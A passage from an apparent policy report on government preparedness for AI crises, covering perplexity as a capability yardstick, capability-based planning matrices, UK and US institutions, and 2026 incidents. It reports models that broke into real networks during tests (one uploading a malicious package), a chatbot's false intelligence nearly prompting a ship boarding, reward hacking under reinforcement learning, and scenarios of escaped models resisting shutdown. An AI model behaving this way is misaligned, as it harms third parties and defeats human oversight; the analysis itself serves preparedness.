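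How well each country adopts the model also matters, as Richard Danzig argued in OpenAI's interviews. A ministry that forbids its staff to use AI, or has no secure computers to run it on, gets little from even the best model. A country with a weaker model but more chips might run a hundred times as many copies. That would help it search for software flaws, but perhaps not plan a campaign, where one excellent plan is more useful than a hundred mediocre ones.

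The American centre's mandate covers part of this, since NIST says it includes evaluating American and adversary systems, the adoption of foreign systems and the state of international competition. But people who test models aren't experts on hospitals' repair rates or the quality of military staff work. Somebody would have to combine their results with reports from the armed forces, intelligence agencies and infrastructure companies. Many of Pruet and colleagues' questions for AI developers would also need this kind of joint answer.

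### The dispute over a common yardstick

Governments and companies would find it easier to assess AI systems if they could agree on one measure of how advanced a model is. On 30 November 2026 OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). A laboratory would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as the yardstick.

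A language model gives a probability to every possible next token. If it gave the actual tokens in a passage probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, its perplexity is 1/(*p*₁*p*₂…*p*ₙ)^(1/*n*). For four tokens with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, the perplexity is the fourth root of 64, or about 2.8. The model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between 2.8 equally likely tokens each time, and a better model has a lower perplexity.

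One advantage of perplexity is that testers need only text that the model has not seen, rather than simulated networks or volunteers. It also does not saturate, as an examination does when every model scores 97 percent, and it has fallen fairly steadily as developers have used more computing power for training.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic answered on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's own figures and offered to collaborate, but made three objections:

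- Perplexity misses much of what makes models capable. Companies now get large improvements from training after the text-prediction stage, from tools and from letting models reason for longer.
- It is easy to game. A laboratory could, for example, stop improving its model's predictions of ordinary text while making it better at everything else.
- A limit on perplexity would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. This can make a model much more capable without lowering its perplexity, and it can also teach the model to earn the reward in ways its developers did not want.

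AISI's results support the first objection. Mythos Preview completed more steps of The Last Ones as its token budget grew, although its perplexity on a given text would have been the same at every budget. A limit based on perplexity would therefore treat an attack run on a small token budget as equally advanced as one run on a large budget.

The measure also has no obvious value that corresponds to human ability, which is what Altman and Brockman want to limit. Shlegeris and colleagues found in *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (2022) that even fairly small models of that time beat people at this task, even though they could not have broken into a company's network.

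Comparing perplexity between laboratories' models also requires care, because companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models give a whole passage the same probability, 1 in 2²⁰⁰. The one that divides it into 100 tokens has a perplexity of 4, while the one that divides it into 50 has a perplexity of 16. Testers can solve this by calculating perplexity per character instead.

Perplexity might still be useful as a trigger for further testing. Laboratories could agree to call in outside testers whenever a new model's perplexity on a secret set of texts fell by a certain amount, or whenever they spent more than a certain amount on reinforcement learning. The testers would then have to give the model real programming work to find out whether it could replace a million programmers.

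## Assessing what governments could do in an AI crisis

If testers confirm that the laboratory's model can replace a million programmers, officials need to know what they can do about it and whether they can do it in time. Players in crisis exercises have produced long wish-lists of response capabilities, but each list reflects the scenario that prompted it. Capability-based planning is a more systematic way to identify the capabilities needed. Planners write a varied set of scenarios, work out what a government would have to be able to do in each, and compare that with what it can do now to find the gaps it needs to fill.

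Much of the reasoning comes from robust decision making, a method that RAND researchers set out in the early 2000s. An analyst tests a plan against many possible futures, looks for those in which it fails, and revises it so that it does tolerably well in more of them. A plan that is second best in nearly every future may be a better choice than one that is ideal in the most likely future but useless in the rest.

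### American and British capability lists

The US Department of Homeland Security published its Target Capabilities List in 2007. Officials had derived it from 15 National Planning Scenarios, 12 of which, as Mengesha and colleagues point out, were about terrorism. The list was therefore weighted towards the capabilities a terrorist attack would require. The scenarios didn't change as the threats did, so years later planners were still working from the worries of the mid-2000s.

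Britain's equivalent is the National Capabilities Assessment. According to the Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026), officials reviewed all 23 of the government's response capabilities in the 2026 assessment and, for the first time, set up a dedicated team to challenge the findings. They have also been assessing local emergency bodies on subjects such as floods, telecoms and cyberattacks. This is an improvement on the system described in the House of Lords report *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021), in which the secretariat coordinating national preparations had no power to formally audit departments' plans. However, the new assessment is internal, so outsiders do not know which capabilities are weak.

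The assessors measure preparedness against "reasonable worst-case scenarios", which describe the worst plausible form of each risk, excluding highly unlikely extremes. The Lords report calls the choice of scenario a subjective judgement. If nobody writes a scenario for an AI crisis, the assessors can't tell whether the government could handle it.

### What the UK risk register leaves out

The 2026 edition of Britain's National Risk Register covers 95 risks and scores each from 1 to 5 for likelihood and for impact. According to the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), assessors consider the next five years for accidents and natural hazards, but only the next two for malicious risks, because those change faster. The two-year horizon that Mengesha and colleagues criticise therefore now applies only to malicious risks. If the laboratory's model were three years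 away, assessors could consider the risk of it escaping by accident, but not the risk of a hostile state using it to attack Britain.

The assessors also exclude risks with a likelihood below 1 in 100,000 per year. A document published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) describes an exception for attacks when credible evidence shows that someone intends and is able to carry them out and that the country is vulnerable. An AI system that does not exist yet is very unlikely to qualify for it.

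This floor alone may not exclude AI. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), led by Alexander Saeri, surveyed 272 experts on 24 kinds of AI risk. For 18 of them, the experts saw at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophic harm within five years, such as more than a million deaths or losses above $100 billion. Spread evenly, that is about 2 percent a year, or 2,000 times the floor. The estimates are for the whole world rather than Britain, and people who study AI risks may overrate them, but they would have to be wrong by a very large factor for AI to fall below the floor.

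A bigger obstacle is that the register classes AI as a chronic risk, one that gradually erodes the economy, security or way of life. An acute risk is a distinct event that needs an emergency response, such as a flood or a terrorist attack. Departments have to show how AI could make acute risks worse, for instance by making cyberattacks faster, but this leaves out crises in which AI itself is the emergency. In February an MP asked whether the next register would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI. The minister replied that the science and technology department had such scenarios in a separate AI risk register (Jarvis, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*). It matters for preparedness whether the people who assess the 23 response capabilities use those scenarios too.

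The UK government has also published five scenarios for AI in 2030, ranging from a "slow burn" to a "take-off". Officials hope departments will use them as a shared baseline for long-term planning, according to Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy*. Mengesha and colleagues criticise the scenarios for describing possible worlds without setting out what a government would have to do in them.

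### Why ranking influenza first was not enough

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report* explains why preparing for influenza left Britain unready for a coronavirus. In 2018 officials told the new health secretary that an influenza pandemic had a 3 percent chance of happening in any year and could kill 750,000 people.

Britain's risk assessments included a scenario for a new infectious disease other than influenza. The 2019 version assumed 200 deaths, compared with 820,000 for influenza. The health department had based it on the SARS outbreak of 2002–03, although its expert advisers had warned that they could not estimate the likelihood or impact of anything beyond that. Britain had therefore not planned for a pandemic of any disease other than influenza.

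The Inquiry found that planners had also treated widespread illness and death as inevitable and focused on coping with them. Exercise Cygnus had the same flaw. The plan was also too loosely connected to the risk assessment, so nobody built the capacity for mass testing, contact tracing and isolation.

Capability-based planning is meant to make that connection. A planner who asks what it would take to stop a disease from spreading will probably list testing, whatever the disease. But the method would have helped only if the planners had included a disease they thought worth trying to stop. Their scenarios needed to vary more, in severity as well as cause.

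Katharine Hammond, who ran the coordinating secretariat from 2016 to 2020, told the Inquiry that planning for several kinds of pandemic would have taken too many resources. She preferred to identify capabilities through good risk assessment and adapt them quickly as events unfolded. That is reasonable if the capabilities already exist, but a government cannot easily adapt a testing system it has not built. The Inquiry recommended using several scenarios for each risk and giving less weight to likelihood. The government now plans for diseases that spread by any of five routes.

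### The framework of Mengesha and colleagues

In August 2026 Mengesha and colleagues proposed a way to do this for AI. They begin with four classes of threat and describe each with three yes-or-no questions, called axes.

| Threat class | Yes-or-no questions |
|---|---|
| Loss of control | Do only a few people have the AI? Is the harm tangible? Has the AI begun to improve itself? |
| Concentration of power | Does somebody intend the outcome? Does the user have authority to use the AI this way? Does the AI act without human approval? |
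| AI and biology | Does somebody intend the outcome? Does the user have authority? Do only a few people have the AI? |
| AI and cyberattacks | Does somebody intend the outcome? Do only a few people have the AI? Does it act without human approval? |

Three questions with two answers each give eight combinations, and the planners find a scenario for each. In the biology class, one scenario could be a small terrorist group using a restricted model, and another an accident at one of many licensed laboratories. When several scenarios fit a combination, the planners take the most severe. Four classes should produce 32 scenarios, although the paper refers to 28 in one place and 29 in another.

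Next they list 65 response capabilities, each written as a function applied to a target. Raters then judge each capability in each scenario, starting with three yes-or-no tests, or gates:

- Applicable (*A*): does the scenario create a need for it?
- Deployable (*D*): could a generally competent government improvise it in time?
- Necessary (*N*): would the response fail without it, because nothing could take its place?

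Effectiveness (*E*) and externalities (*X*) are each scored from 1 to 3. For effectiveness, 1 is a negligible effect and 3 is a change in the course of the crisis. Externalities are harmful side effects, where 1 is only money and effort spent and 3 is severe harm that lasts for years or falls on people who were in little danger. Each scenario also has a severity (*S*), where 1 is a national crisis, 2 a global catastrophe and 3 a threat to human survival.

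Timing can change these ratings. Cutting off an escaped model in its first hour might stop it, but doing so a week later might only damage the economy. Raters therefore step through the scenario to the earliest point at which the need exists, a well-meaning government would know about it and agree to act, and the action could reach its target. They judge effectiveness and side effects at that point.

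A government then picks a decision rule that matches its priorities.

| Rule | Condition | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| No-regret | *A* = 1, *E* ≥ 2, *X* ≤ 2 | It helps and causes no severe harm |
| Decisive-only | *E* = 3, *X* ≤ 2 | It changes the course of the crisis and causes no severe harm |
| Do-no-harm | *E* ≥ 2, *X* = 1 | It helps and costs only money and effort |
| Load-bearing | *N* = 1, *E* ≥ 2 | It helps and nothing can replace it |
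| Worst-case | *N* = 1, *E* ≥ 2, *S* = 3 | It helps, nothing can replace it, and human survival is at stake |

A capability's score under a rule is the share of scenarios in which it meets the rule's condition. Deployability shows which of the chosen capabilities the government has to prepare in advance, but it is not part of any rule.

### A worked example

This matrix has three response capabilities and four scenarios, with invented ratings.

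| | Criminals hack hospitals (*S* = 1) | Virus made with AI (*S* = 2) | Escaped model spreads worldwide (*S* = 3) | Self-improving model resists shutdown at one site (*S* = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate agencies | *N* 0, *E* 2, *X* 1 | *N* 1, *E* 2, *X* 1 | *N* 0, *E* 2, *X* 1 | *N* 0, *E* 2, *X* 1 |
| Restore essential services | *N* 1, *E* 3, *X* 1 | *N* 0, *E* 2, *X* 1 | *N* 1, *E* 2, *X* 1 | Not applicable |
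| Cut off computers | *N* 0, *E* 2, *X* 3 | Not applicable | *N* 1, *E* 3, *X* 3 | *N* 1, *E* 3, *X* 2 |

Coordination passes the no-regret rule in all four scenarios, restoring services passes in three, and cutting off computers passes in one. Cutting off computers does badly because it would disconnect many customers the hospital hackers had not threatened, and a worldwide shutdown would do lasting economic damage.

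The worst-case rule reverses the ranking. Cutting off computers passes in two scenarios, restoring services passes in one, and coordination passes in none. Coordination still helps in the two most severe scenarios, but these ratings assume that officials could find some substitute for it. The rule also ignores side effects, on the reasoning that almost any harm is acceptable when survival is at stake.

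A footnote in the paper applies the worst-case rule to scenarios with a severity of 2 as well as 3. In the example, coordination would then pass in one scenario and tie with restoring services. A government should therefore decide what counts as a worst case before it looks at the ranking.

The matrix can also show how to improve a capability. Suppose engineers found a way to disconnect one dangerous system without shutting down the rest of a data centre, reducing the side-effect score from 3 to 2 in the hospital and escape scenarios. Cutting off computers would then meet the no-regret rule in three scenarios instead of one.

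Mengesha and colleagues describe a no-regret capability as one that never backfires, but their formula counts only the scenarios in which it helps. When a capability is not applicable to a scenario, raters leave its other scores blank, so they don't record the harm it might do there. If a government has a legal right to cut off computers, for example, a leader trying to seize power could use it against newspapers and political opponents. To find no-regret actions, raters would also have to score the side effects of having each capability in scenarios that do not call for it.

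### What the pilot found

Mengesha and colleagues tried the method on 13 of the 65 capabilities. Members of the research team did the ratings, with at most two people rating each capability. The team describes the results as tentative, which seems right. The most useful findings are about the general nature of the problem.

All but one of the 13 capabilities needed preparation. The gap between what the scenarios required and what a competent government could improvise was 62 percent for loss of control and 57 percent for concentration of power, but only 38 percent for biology and 36 percent for cyberattacks. These differences are plausible, since most governments already have health and cybersecurity agencies, but few have an office whose staff know how to shut down an escaped AI.

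Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked at or near the top under most of the rules. Mengesha and colleagues suggest that a government could therefore start on coordination before deciding which risks it cares about most. However, four of the five rules require an effectiveness of at least 2, so some agreement between them is built in. Under the decisive-only rule, which raised the requirement to 3, mobilising institutions dropped to 4 percent of scenarios, while containing an AI system already in use rose to 32 percent. Coordination seems to help a little in almost all scenarios but to resolve very few on its own.

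Some loss-of-control scenarios needed 12 of the 13 capabilities, with no substitute for any. If each of the 12 worked 90 percent of the time, independently of the others, all 12 would work at once only 28 percent of the time (0.9¹²). Perfecting one would raise that to 31 percent. A government that fills one gap a year would therefore see little benefit for a long time. Real responses may fail less completely, because a slow or partial shutdown could still limit the damage.

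In one scenario, "Winning the AGI Race", the raters found no capability that would be indispensable or decisive. Either the list lacks something important, or an emergency response can't solve the problem of a country winning the race. If an emergency response can't solve it, governments would have to deal with the race beforehand, through deterrence or agreements.

Hammond's worry about resources also applies here. With 65 capabilities and 28 scenarios, the full matrix has 1,820 combinations, and each needs up to five judgements from several raters. Mengesha and colleagues tried using language models as raters to save time, but say researchers would first have to check the models' ratings against experts' ratings.

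### Can planners avoid prediction?

The framework is attractive mainly because planners can use it without agreeing on how likely each scenario is. For example, they can check who has the legal power to shut down an escaped model without making any forecast about AI.

Other parts do require forecasts of how an escaped model would behave, though not of how likely an escape is. To rate how effective cutting off computers would be, raters have to estimate how quickly the model would spread, whether it could hide and whether it had already copied itself abroad. The same uncertainties left players in Robot Insurgency unsure how to fight the rogue agents.

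Choosing the scenarios also involves a kind of prediction, because every scenario counts equally and the ranking therefore depends on how many there are of each kind. Under the load-bearing rule, cutting off computers and restoring services tie in the worked example, with two scenarios each. If the planners added three more versions of the hospital attack with the same ratings, restoring services would lead by five to two, although nobody would have learned anything new about AI. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that the make-up of the library acts as a hidden set of weights. Their axes at least make the choices visible, which was not the case for the 15 American scenarios.

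The library also leans towards extreme cases. Jackson (2026) argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that complex systems make some AI accidents inevitable, and that many future incidents could cost from millions to billions of dollars without becoming national catastrophes. Enough of them could cancel out much of AI's benefit. Adding more accidents of this size to the library would probably raise the ranking of repair and recovery, and lower that of methods of containing a rogue superintelligence.

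To check that their scenarios were reasonable, Mengesha and colleagues compared them with the British government's five worlds for 2030. Every scenario could occur in at least two of those worlds, though the team did the matching itself. Only about 14 percent of the scenarios could occur in the "slow burn" world, so a minister who expects that world could accept the method and still see little reason to pay for most of the list.

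Planners can least avoid forecasts when deciding how to spend money. Suppose a ministry can afford either to restore services after a hospital attack or to contain an escaped model. The chance of a hospital attack in the next two years is one in two, and containment would prevent 1,000 times as much harm if a model escaped as restoring services would after an attack. Containment then prevents more expected harm only if the chance of an escape is above 1 in 2,000. An expert who puts that chance at one in ten would choose containment, while one who puts it at one in ten thousand would choose to restore services, and planners cannot use the matrix to settle the disagreement.

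The method is therefore most convincing for cheap measures that help in many scenarios, such as agreeing who is in charge. For expensive measures against a single danger, planners still need to estimate how likely that danger is. A rough estimate is often enough. In this example, they only have to decide whether the chance is above or below 1 in 2,000.

### From a list to a plan

A matrix can show that a government needs to be able to cut off computers, but someone still has to write a plan that specifies whom to call and in what order. Earlier studies cover fewer threats in more depth. A 2025 RAND paper by Boudreaux, Vermeer and colleagues outlines a plan for one class of crisis, loss of control. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), by Wasil, Smith and colleagues, examines how well the US federal government could detect and respond to three threats: an AI that escapes human control, a foreign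 actor that steals a powerful model, and users who get around a public model's safeguards to develop biological weapons. Mengesha and colleagues say each of these works covers one class of threat, which slightly understates the scope of *AI Emergency Preparedness*.

The studies also differ in which government they assess. Wasil and colleagues looked for gaps in an existing government. Mengesha and colleagues assumed a generally competent government, so their ratings show what a state would need rather than what Britain or the United States has. The same capability may be easy for one country and hard for another. For example, a government can order a data centre on its own territory to disconnect a dangerous model, but if the data centre is abroad, it has to persuade another government to give the order.

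Planners could use the broad matrix to decide which plans to write, then do a study like Wasil and colleagues' for each. They would also need to update the scenarios whenever agreed signposts appeared, or the list would go out of date, as the American one did.

Mengesha and colleagues suggest starting with coordination, by naming a lead institution for each class of crisis and checking which contacts with AI companies and allies would work in an emergency. This costs little, but Britain's experience suggests it is not easy. The British government gives each risk to a lead department, and a 2022 review found that this arrangement could stall in new kinds of crisis. Departments were sometimes reluctant to take responsibility, and the Cabinet Office was sometimes reluctant to give it up. The Covid-19 Inquiry recommended abolishing the arrangement for emergencies that affect the whole of government.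 The UK government has kept lead departments, but says the Cabinet Office now has a plan for each catastrophic risk, with indicative thresholds for taking over. Mengesha and colleagues found no body responsible for working out which capabilities an AI crisis would require across departments.

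## What governments have done and what real incidents have tested

In December 2025 the US Congress ordered the Pentagon to set up a committee on AI systems more advanced than any in existence. The committee seems to be one of the few official bodies in the world legally required to consider AGI. Other governments have held workshops or passed general AI laws. In 2026 several real incidents raised problems that players had faced in exercises.

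### The Pentagon's AGI committee

*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (U.S. Congress, 2025), part of the annual act that authorises American defence spending, required the secretary of defence to establish an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026. The deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff co-chair it. The other members include the second-ranking officers of the armed services and the officials in charge of research, intelligence, purchasing and the budget. An earlier bill in the U.S. Senate (2025) called it the Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee.

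The committee has six duties:

- write a policy for evaluating, adopting and governing systems that approach or achieve AGI;
- analyse which technologies could lead to AGI, and when;
- assess how adversaries might use AI, including whether they are pursuing AGI;
- work out how advanced AI in military networks would affect future commanders;
- develop a strategy for adopting AI, with ways for people to override it and measurable goals;
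- find ways to defend against adversaries' AI.

Most of the six duties are about using AI well and keeping up with rivals. The duty to plan for human override comes closest to the Robot Insurgency scenario, but it concerns the Pentagon's own systems. None of the duties calls for a playbook for an AI that nobody controls. The law also doesn't define AGI, so the members have to choose a definition before they can say how close anyone is to it.

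The committee has to meet at least once every three months. If a laboratory gave the government a month's notice of a new model, as in Mitre's example, there would be only about a one in three chance of a scheduled meeting in that month. That is fine for a body that studies the problem, but somebody else would have to respond to the laboratory. The committee's public report is due on 31 January 2027 and may have a classified annex. The committee does not seem to have published anything yet. Its legal authority ends on 31 December 2027, so unless Congress renews that authority, the committee will not exist if AGI arrives in 2028.

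The same act requires a standard way of assessing the AI models that the Pentagon already uses, according to the legal research institute LawAI. Such work needs staff, but the office that has overseen the armed forces' responsible use of AI since 2022 had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026, according to an audit reported in Oliverio's *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). The head of the Pentagon's chief AI office sits on the new committee. In November the Pentagon renamed that office the Super Intelligence Office without changing its mission, as Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026) reports.

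### Who could delay a model's release

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (Executive Office of the President, 2026), an order that comes close to arranging Mitre's telephone call in advance. Companies may volunteer to give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026). The order also provides for classified tests of models and a clearinghouse for AI cybersecurity.

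This gives testers a month they might not otherwise have had. But a company that expected an unwelcome result could decline to volunteer. The review also exempts open models. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), this made no sense to an executive briefed on the policy, because such models can be just as dangerous. The exemption probably changes little for Chinese models, since Chinese companies would be unlikely to hand over their work early. It matters more for American developers, because nobody can withdraw an open model once people have downloaded it.

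In September six AI companies signed a further agreement with the White House on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that this agreement is also voluntary. Export law may give the government a stronger tool. OECD's *CIA Director Compares Advanced AI to Digital Nuclear Weapons* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, reports that the United States placed export controls on two Anthropic models in June. Software wrote the entry, so it is weak evidence. If it is right, Washington can restrict who uses a finished model abroad, which is different from postponing its release at home.

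In October the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, took over the White House's AI portfolio, according to *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026). This at least makes it clearer whom a laboratory should call. Clayton can presumably learn about foreign programmes faster than most officials, but his job is to lead policy discussions, which does not by itself give him the power to make a company wait.

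The European Union has more formal powers. Under its AI Act of 2024, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have to report serious incidents to the European Commission, which can order a company to restrict or recall a model. The Commission would need evidence and would have to follow a procedure, and the act does not cover systems used only for defence or national security. China's national emergency plan, revised in 2025, includes AI safety among the risks it covers, but there is little public information about which office would act or how quickly. The American committee's January report may describe what the Pentagon believes about Chinese work on AGI, unless that part goes into the classified annex.

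### Canada's scenario workshop

On 26 March 2025 about 30 security officials, AI researchers and industry representatives met in Ottawa for a day to discuss what AI might mean for national security by 2030. The hosts were the Privy Council Office, which supports Canada's prime minister and cabinet, and the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a think tank. *AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, describes how the organisers built their scenarios.

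The organisers started with three uncertainties. AI progress could follow any of five paths, from a stall to exponential growth. People might or might not be able to control the systems reliably. There could be many leading developers, two close rivals or only one. This gave 30 possible combinations, from which the organisers chose five.

| Scenario | AI in 2030 | Main danger | Suggested response |
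|---|---|---|---|
| AI stall | Little better than today, but easier to control | Misuse by criminals and terrorists | Promote adoption and strengthen cyber defences |
| Precarious precipice | Very capable, and perhaps one breakthrough from AGI | Sudden shifts in power, accidents, people losing influence over decisions | Manage disruption and coordinate regulation |
| Hypercompetition | Two or more superintelligences under human control | War between their owners | International cooperation to reduce the risk of conflict |
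| Hyperpower | One superintelligence under human control | Global tyranny | International cooperation so that it serves everyone |
| Rogue superintelligence | At least one that nobody controls | Human extinction | International cooperation to prevent its development |

The organisers favoured extreme scenarios because governments neglect them. They included two in which superintelligence can be controlled because some companies and policymakers are counting on that, although the organisers think it very unlikely. That is a good reason to include a scenario, but a ranking by likelihood would not take it into account.

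The five scenarios do not include AGI on its own, because it was expected to turn into superintelligence almost at once. This leaves planners without a scenario for the first weeks in which a laboratory has a million AI programmers but no superintelligence yet, when officials would have the most influence.

Events have also overtaken one of the scenarios. In the "precarious precipice" of 2030, AI agents complete tasks that would take a human expert several hours or days. By spring 2026, Claude Mythos Preview had already completed a 20-hour task of this kind in AISI's network test. A scenario can still be useful with the wrong date, but a department that had scheduled its preparations for 2029 would have reason to bring them forward.

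Many of the recommendations call for international action. The participants wanted governments to prevent AGI until a legitimate process judged the risk tolerable, and to consider agreed rules for sabotage and retaliation, much as Hendrycks and colleagues propose. Canada cannot do either alone. Cass-Beggs and da Mota suggest that countries outside the leading AI powers draft agreements for those powers to join later. That is sensible, but a Canadian official would also need to know which department could disconnect a data centre in Quebec, which this kind of workshop does not establish. Britain's review of its 23 response capabilities would help such an official more.

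### What AI companies are rehearsing

AI companies also hold their own exercises. *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reported on 9 October that senior executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies were privately working through what would happen after a catastrophe caused by AI. They thought the most likely catastrophe was a cyberattack that cut off banking, internet access, or even power and water. Many industry insiders expected a major event within 6 to 12 months.

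The rehearsals seem mostly political. The planners assume that Democrats in Congress would move quickly to shut AI down, but would then find that the economy depends on building data centres and that people can already download many capable models. Much of the preparation is educating members of Congress, so that the companies can influence the laws that leaders turn to after the event. OpenAI told Curi that its teams discuss a range of scenarios and do not treat them as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment. The account relies largely on unnamed insiders, and the companies may also run technical drills that nobody described to Curi.

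The companies are probably right about legislation. In an emergency, legislators tend to use whatever text is ready, as Britain's did in 2020 with the powers that officials had drafted after Exercise Cygnus. If only the companies have prepared a draft, it will reflect their interests, so governments have good reason to write their own beforehand.

A draft bill in the House of Representatives would require a "kill switch" for advanced AI. It has support from both parties and some companies, but experts told Curi they doubted that anyone could turn off all AI systems. The players in Robot Insurgency had the same doubt. A developer can switch off a model on its own computers, but not copies that other people have downloaded.

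### The false report about a Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, a false intelligence report circulated through the US military. It said that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. CNN revealed the error in September and reported that an AI chatbot had produced the central claim (Lillis and Cohen, 2026, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*).

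Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, sets out their findings:

1. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo.
2. The analyst used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report, which looked like any other.
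3. The military prepared to intercept the ship. Aircraft were in the air, and armed personnel were getting ready to board.
4. Officials looked at the underlying intelligence, found the mistake and called off the operation.

CNN had four unnamed sources, two of whom described the preparations for boarding. It could not find out what the ship was really carrying, and neither the Pentagon nor the regional special operations command responded to its questions. Although the story depends on CNN's reporting alone, it draws on several people's accounts and is specific enough to use with care.

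How close it came to war is much less certain. One source said the episode "almost started a war". Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, goes further, writing that it could have led to human extinction, but adds no independent evidence of the near miss. There is a precedent for a milder outcome. In 1993 the United States accused a Chinese ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. Inspectors searched it in a Saudi port and found none. China was furious, but there was no fighting. That search was agreed, though, and an armed boarding during a regional war would have been more dangerous.

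In RAND's exercises, players wanted the government to be able to analyse an attack rapidly. The analyst had something like that ability, and it made the situation worse. Quick answers need checking, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose one ship in 1,000 carries weapons parts, and a chatbot correctly flags 90 percent of those ships but also flags 1 percent of the others. Among 100,000 ships, it would flag 90 that carry parts and 999 that don't, so only about one flag in 12 would be right. If the analyst already had good reason to suspect the ship, and one in ten such ships carried parts, about 91 percent of the flags would be right. A commander cannot tell from a polished report which case applies.

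The Pentagon's principles require military AI to be traceable and reliable. But CNN found that different parts of the armed forces use different systems and safety procedures, with no single standard for verifying what AI produces. Somebody with access to the original intelligence read it in time to stop the boarding. Players who ask for fast attribution should probably also ask for a way to trace any claim to its evidence within the hour.

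### Models that broke into real systems

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' networks during tests. Anthropic announced four such incidents between 30 July and 9 September. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published that September, it said that it had told the models they were in a simulation, but that a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. One of the models, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

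The incidents had two causes. One was a misconfigured connection, which engineers can correct. The other, which is much harder to deal with, was the models' behaviour. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, and it judged this behaviour to be misaligned. Biddle criticises those who take the incidents as a sign that AI has bad intentions, and compares the incidents to a guided missile that veers off course after people launch it. But a model that keeps attacking after signs that the target is real is dangerous even without bad intentions.

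Attribution was easy in this case because Anthropic was running the tests. It knew which model was involved and could stop it. Outsiders still depended on the company's own account of what had happened and why, as officials did in the European exercise on FlowGPT. Anthropic reported finding no attempt at concealment in the four cases. That may well be true, but a government would want its own testers to read the records before relying on that finding.

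Criminal use of AI is harder to trace. Curi describes a recent campaign against South Korean financial organisations in which a hacker from China allegedly used Chinese AI models to steal the data of tens of thousands of bank customers. The hacker also asked an American tool, Claude Code, where to sell the data. The security company CrowdStrike reconstructed the campaign. An official who heard only that Chinese AI had attacked South Korean banks might suspect the Chinese government, although nothing in Curi's account implicates it. The president in Robot Insurgency would also need to know whether the Chinese government was behind an attack that came from China.

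### The cryptography disclosure

The cryptography disclosure of December 2026 is the closest real event to Mitre's call, because Anthropic and OpenAI told the government what their unreleased models had found before telling the public. The players in Two Moonshots had to decide how to respond to a similar claim that they could not check.

The real case went more smoothly, for reasons that may not apply next time. Both companies chose to come forward. Nobody was known to be exploiting the weaknesses, so there was time to talk. Most importantly, officials already had replacement standards, so they did not have to invent a response. It is unclear whether the early-access arrangements in the June order helped.

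Secrecy made the response a little awkward. Three days before the companies publicly disclosed the new danger, the NSA urged operators of sensitive networks to speed up their switch to those standards, so many had to act without knowing why. A foreign intelligence agency could also have guessed from the sudden urgency that something had happened, much as Soviet scientists once drew conclusions from American physicists' silence. Warning people without alerting rivals is difficult, and the exercises in this field seem to have given it little attention.

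### How the three cases compare with the exercises

| | Chinese ship | Break-ins during tests | Cryptography |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who knew first | Officials who checked the original intelligence | Unclear, but the developers gave the public explanation | The two companies |
| How fast people found the cause | Before the boarding, but after aircraft had taken off | Anthropic published its assessment in September, after disclosures that began on 30 July | At once, since the companies made the discovery themselves |
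| Whether a plan existed | General principles, but no common way to check AI's work | No public plan, and the kill switch was only a bill | Yes, replacement standards designed for another threat |
| Who could act | The military, which called off its own operation | The companies, which controlled the tests | The companies controlled disclosure, and agencies could press networks to switch |

In each case, the people who explained what had happened already had the records they needed, whether raw intelligence, details of the test or the mathematics, and didn't have to get them from an unwilling company or a foreign government. In Robot Insurgency, the attackers' machines were spread around the world, and many belonged to private owners. A government preparing for that kind of attack would have to arrange access to such records beforehand, and none of these incidents tested whether a government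 could do so.

The way these incidents became public may also make governments and companies look better than they are. Somebody told reporters about the ship, and the companies disclosed the rest. If another false report had led to a boarding that officials never recognised as a mistake, it would not be on the list. Even if these cases were a fair sample, three successes out of three would be compatible with a long-run failure rate of up to 71 percent, by the method used earlier for repeated wargames.

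None of the incidents involved a superintelligence, and none of the AI systems is known to have resisted being stopped. So the incidents provide no evidence on whether officials could contain a system that copied itself abroad or anticipated their next move. They also did not require Washington and Beijing to work together. The incident with the ship could have led to urgent talks between the two governments, but the mistake was discovered first.

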